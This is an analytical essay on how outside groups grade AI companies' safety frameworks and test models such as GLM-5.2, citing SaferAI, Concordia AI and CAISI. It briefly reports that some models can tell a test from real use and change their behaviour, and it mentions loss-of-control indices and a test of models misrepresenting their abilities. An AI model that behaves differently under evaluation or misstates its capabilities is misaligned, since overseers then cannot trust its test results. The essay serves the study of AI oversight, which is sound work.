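Risk analysis is the most demanding part. A company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should choose one measurement that shows the danger rising and another that shows whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company accepts at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model causes 1,000 deaths. It might require its filters to block 99% of dangerous requests if novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices without it. If the filters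 block only 95%, the company pauses. It should also explain why 99% is enough.

All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them.

| Group | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
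| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion. That score is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%. In 2023 the Cambridge reviewers had given it 82% against the British government's list of good practices. The two groups read different documents, but much of the difference in scores probably comes from the standards they used, since SaferAI asked for the kind of assurance people expect from a nuclear plant. The percentages are therefore less informative than the specific gaps.

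#### Naver, G42 and Cohere

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, which is unsurprising because its framework mostly sets catastrophic risks aside. But low scores weren't limited to companies outside the United States. Half of the 12 companies scored about 18% or less, and only three are based outside the country, so at least three of the low scorers are American.

Cohere and G42 did better than most American companies on one criterion, whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Both scored 25%, as did Microsoft, because they mention a similar role without describing it in detail. Anthropic scored 75%, and the median was zero.

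METR found all nine of its common elements in G42's framework, yet G42 can't have scored above 34% in SaferAI's rating. A framework can have every standard part and still leave most of SaferAI's questions unanswered. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so another group should check the score.

Naver's score is out of date because it is based on the 2024 framework, which the company replaced in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They recommend change logs, which would let readers tell sensible updates from weakened commitments.

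The grading's designers acknowledge that they scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score through better wording alone. This would be harder if graders gave no credit for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most of the 12 use about serious steps such as pausing development. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

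#### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, had earlier done a simpler check of whether the companies had kept the commitments they made in Seoul. On February 19, 2025, nine days after the deadline, it announced letter grades for the 16 original signatories. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

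Meta had published a framework by then and still fell short, so the tracker was stricter than a count of documents. It was also quick enough that journalists could use the grades while the missed deadline was still news, whereas SaferAI's 780 scores took much longer to produce. A campaign needs both kinds of grading, but if it can do only one, a short table published the week after a deadline will probably put more pressure on companies.

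### Checking whether companies keep their promises

The best evidence on this comes from the 2023 White House commitments, and it isn't very encouraging. Wang and colleagues studied 16 companies, 14 of them American, and found public evidence that they had met an average of 53% of the indicators.

Most of the commitments were achievable, since at least one company got full marks on six of the eight. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed early also tended to do better.

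Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, so those five averaged about 54%. Cohere was among the companies that earned none.

Some of the zeros are unfair, because several of the companies build few models of their own, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. But a company could say that it limits access to its model weights and has a programme to detect insider threats without revealing how either works.

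Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did about each part of it and what they would not have done otherwise. The second piece of information would also be useful from companies in Seoul, Beijing or Abu Dhabi, because a company can easily sign a pledge to do things it already does.

Precise promises are much easier to check. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and anyone could see whether it did, but nobody outside the company could have checked a promise to "release responsibly". Checking promises about what happens inside a company requires a reviewer with access, such as METR had at Anthropic.

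### Testing models when the company is silent

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with no safety framework and no hacking scores, and several outside organisations tested it. SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

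Those refusals are good news about Opus, but they make the comparison less certain. A model that refuses a task gets no score for ability, so testers who can't use a version without safeguards may underestimate what the model can do.

The US government's testers reached similar conclusions. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but CAISI thought it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, which could bias its judgement, but a French non-profit found much the same thing.

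Refusal rates matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous material, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested a self-hosted copy, which is more realistic because a capable attacker would use one. The model was best at short, well-defined tasks and showed strong skill in writing custom attack code.

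Other testers have rated Z.ai more favorably. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 12 models as agents through simulated tasks and measured how often they behaved unsafely. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, ranked behind only the Claude models and ahead of several closed models. Z.ai could accurately quote that result and a critic could accurately quote SaferAI's, so readers need to know what a test measured before they accept its ranking.

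#### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is designed to show whether companies are improving, which one-off tests can't do. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and follows four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, and a capable model with weak safeguards is the greatest concern. Concordia AI's "Risk Pareto Frontier" includes only models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, if model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, and model B scores 70 and 60, B is excluded because A is more capable and less safe. Most of the models in the group were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They were much more capable than other models but no safer.

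The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The developers differed a great deal:

- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas.
- Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family rose early, then fell in every area except loss of control.
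- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

None of the Chinese developers on that list had published a framework, yet three of them seem to have reduced some of their models' risks. Counting documents would have missed this, as well as Grok, whose developer had a framework.

The monitor's results for 2026 are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The largest increase in the previous year was 50%. Some of the jump may come from changes to the platform rather than to the models, and scoring a few older models with both versions would show how much.

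The figures for loss of control also need care because they rest partly on an honesty test. Misrepresenting its abilities is a bad sign in a model, but the test measures only very indirectly whether people could lose control of the model.

#### A newer tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an American AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including tests of chemical and biological risks. It pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and lets anyone reuse the results. It also does private testing for AI developers, and it built 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own models. These ties are a good reason to read Gray Swan's conflict-of-interest policy and to check how NVIDIA's models score, but they don't invalidate the results.

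### What only the company can disclose

Outside testers can measure what a released model can do, how often it refuses and how easily people get around its safeguards. However, the International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

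Other information exists only inside the company. Testers can find that a model knows little virology, but they can't tell whether its developer removed virology from the training data. Moonshot could report how much its filtering had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score because only Moonshot had a version without the safety measures to compare.

Outsiders have just as much trouble seeing how a developer uses its own models and what unreleased models it has. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says that Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered an unreleased model. Without that report, the public would have had no model to test and no obvious reason to ask about one.

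Outsiders can see, at most, part of a decision to hold a model back. They could see that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but only the company and its vetted security partners knew what they found during the delay. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out, so the delay was its last chance to act on a bad result.

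Outside evaluations usually come too late for that, after a model's release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights came out. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said it planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, on the same basis as other open-weight models.

### Signs of an empty report

A reader can learn a lot in ten minutes by looking for what a report leaves out. These examples all come from real documents.

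DeepSeek's public statement about its safety testing gives no result for any model, so a reader can't tell whether the tests went well.

The Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that Meta's framework left decision-making authority unclear. If a test goes badly the week before a launch, it matters whether a safety officer or the head of sales makes the final decision. xAI had a problem nearly as bad. Reviewers in the same assessment noted that it had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

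**Tests of an older model.** The February 2026 report by Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory has substance, but its change log shows that it carried over the biology and chemistry tests from its first edition. A company that did the same without a change log could present last year's reassuring score alongside this year's model.

**Some safety reports are published long after the model is released.** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had described the first version as experimental. SemiAnalysis found that of the 31 Chinese model releases with safety results, only nine had them by launch day.

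None of these signs proves much on its own. Cohere's framework names its chief scientist as the person who approves releases, but it still came last in SaferAI's grading.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model, names its biology tests and compares Beam with 12 other open models. Beam's developers gave every model three attempts at each question and concluded that Beam had a "Limited" effect on four severe risks. Because the report describes these methods, readers can see weaknesses that a report without such detail would hide. Three AI models graded some of the answers, and all three were among the models Beam was compared with. Comparing Beam only with open models also makes it easier to conclude that it adds little risk.

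### Fairness across languages and legal systems

Most of the groups that grade companies are American or European, and they can easily miss documents in other languages. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated search using English queries. That was reasonable for their 16 companies, but the same search might miss a Chinese-language technical report that Baidu had published only on its own website. Even Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, overlooked some of CAICT's coding tests.

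Translation is now cheap, so finding out that a document exists is harder than reading it. Graders should send each company a list of the documents they found and ask what is missing. They also need someone who knows the field to read the documents in the original language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a page about political content could look like a policy on severe risks when translated into English, and the company would get credit it hadn't earned.

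Another problem is that studies that count public evidence miss information given only to regulators. If a Chinese developer gave the cyberspace regulator thorough biology test results and published nothing, it would score zero in such a study. That score is right for a hospital in Jakarta choosing a model, because the hospital has learned nothing, but wrong as a judgement of how careful the developer is. The same would be true for Mistral if it had sent a full framework only to the EU's AI Office.

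Graders could use two columns, one for what the public can read and one for what a regulator has confirmed receiving. The regulator wouldn't need to reveal the contents. If it refused even to confirm that a document existed, graders would record that in the second column, and the company could raise the refusal with its own government.

More graders outside the West would help too. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already test American and Chinese models together. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that how safe a model appears depends on the language and method of the test. To compare models fairly, graders should therefore ask every model the same questions in at least Chinese and English, and publish the results for each language.

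Local graders also face pressures. CAICT leaves most models' names out of its published results, and Concordia AI wrote a report with Z.ai in September 2026, much as SaferAI had helped G42. There are too few specialists to exclude everyone who has worked with a company. It would be better for two groups in different countries to grade the same documents separately and publish both sets of scores, even where they disagree.
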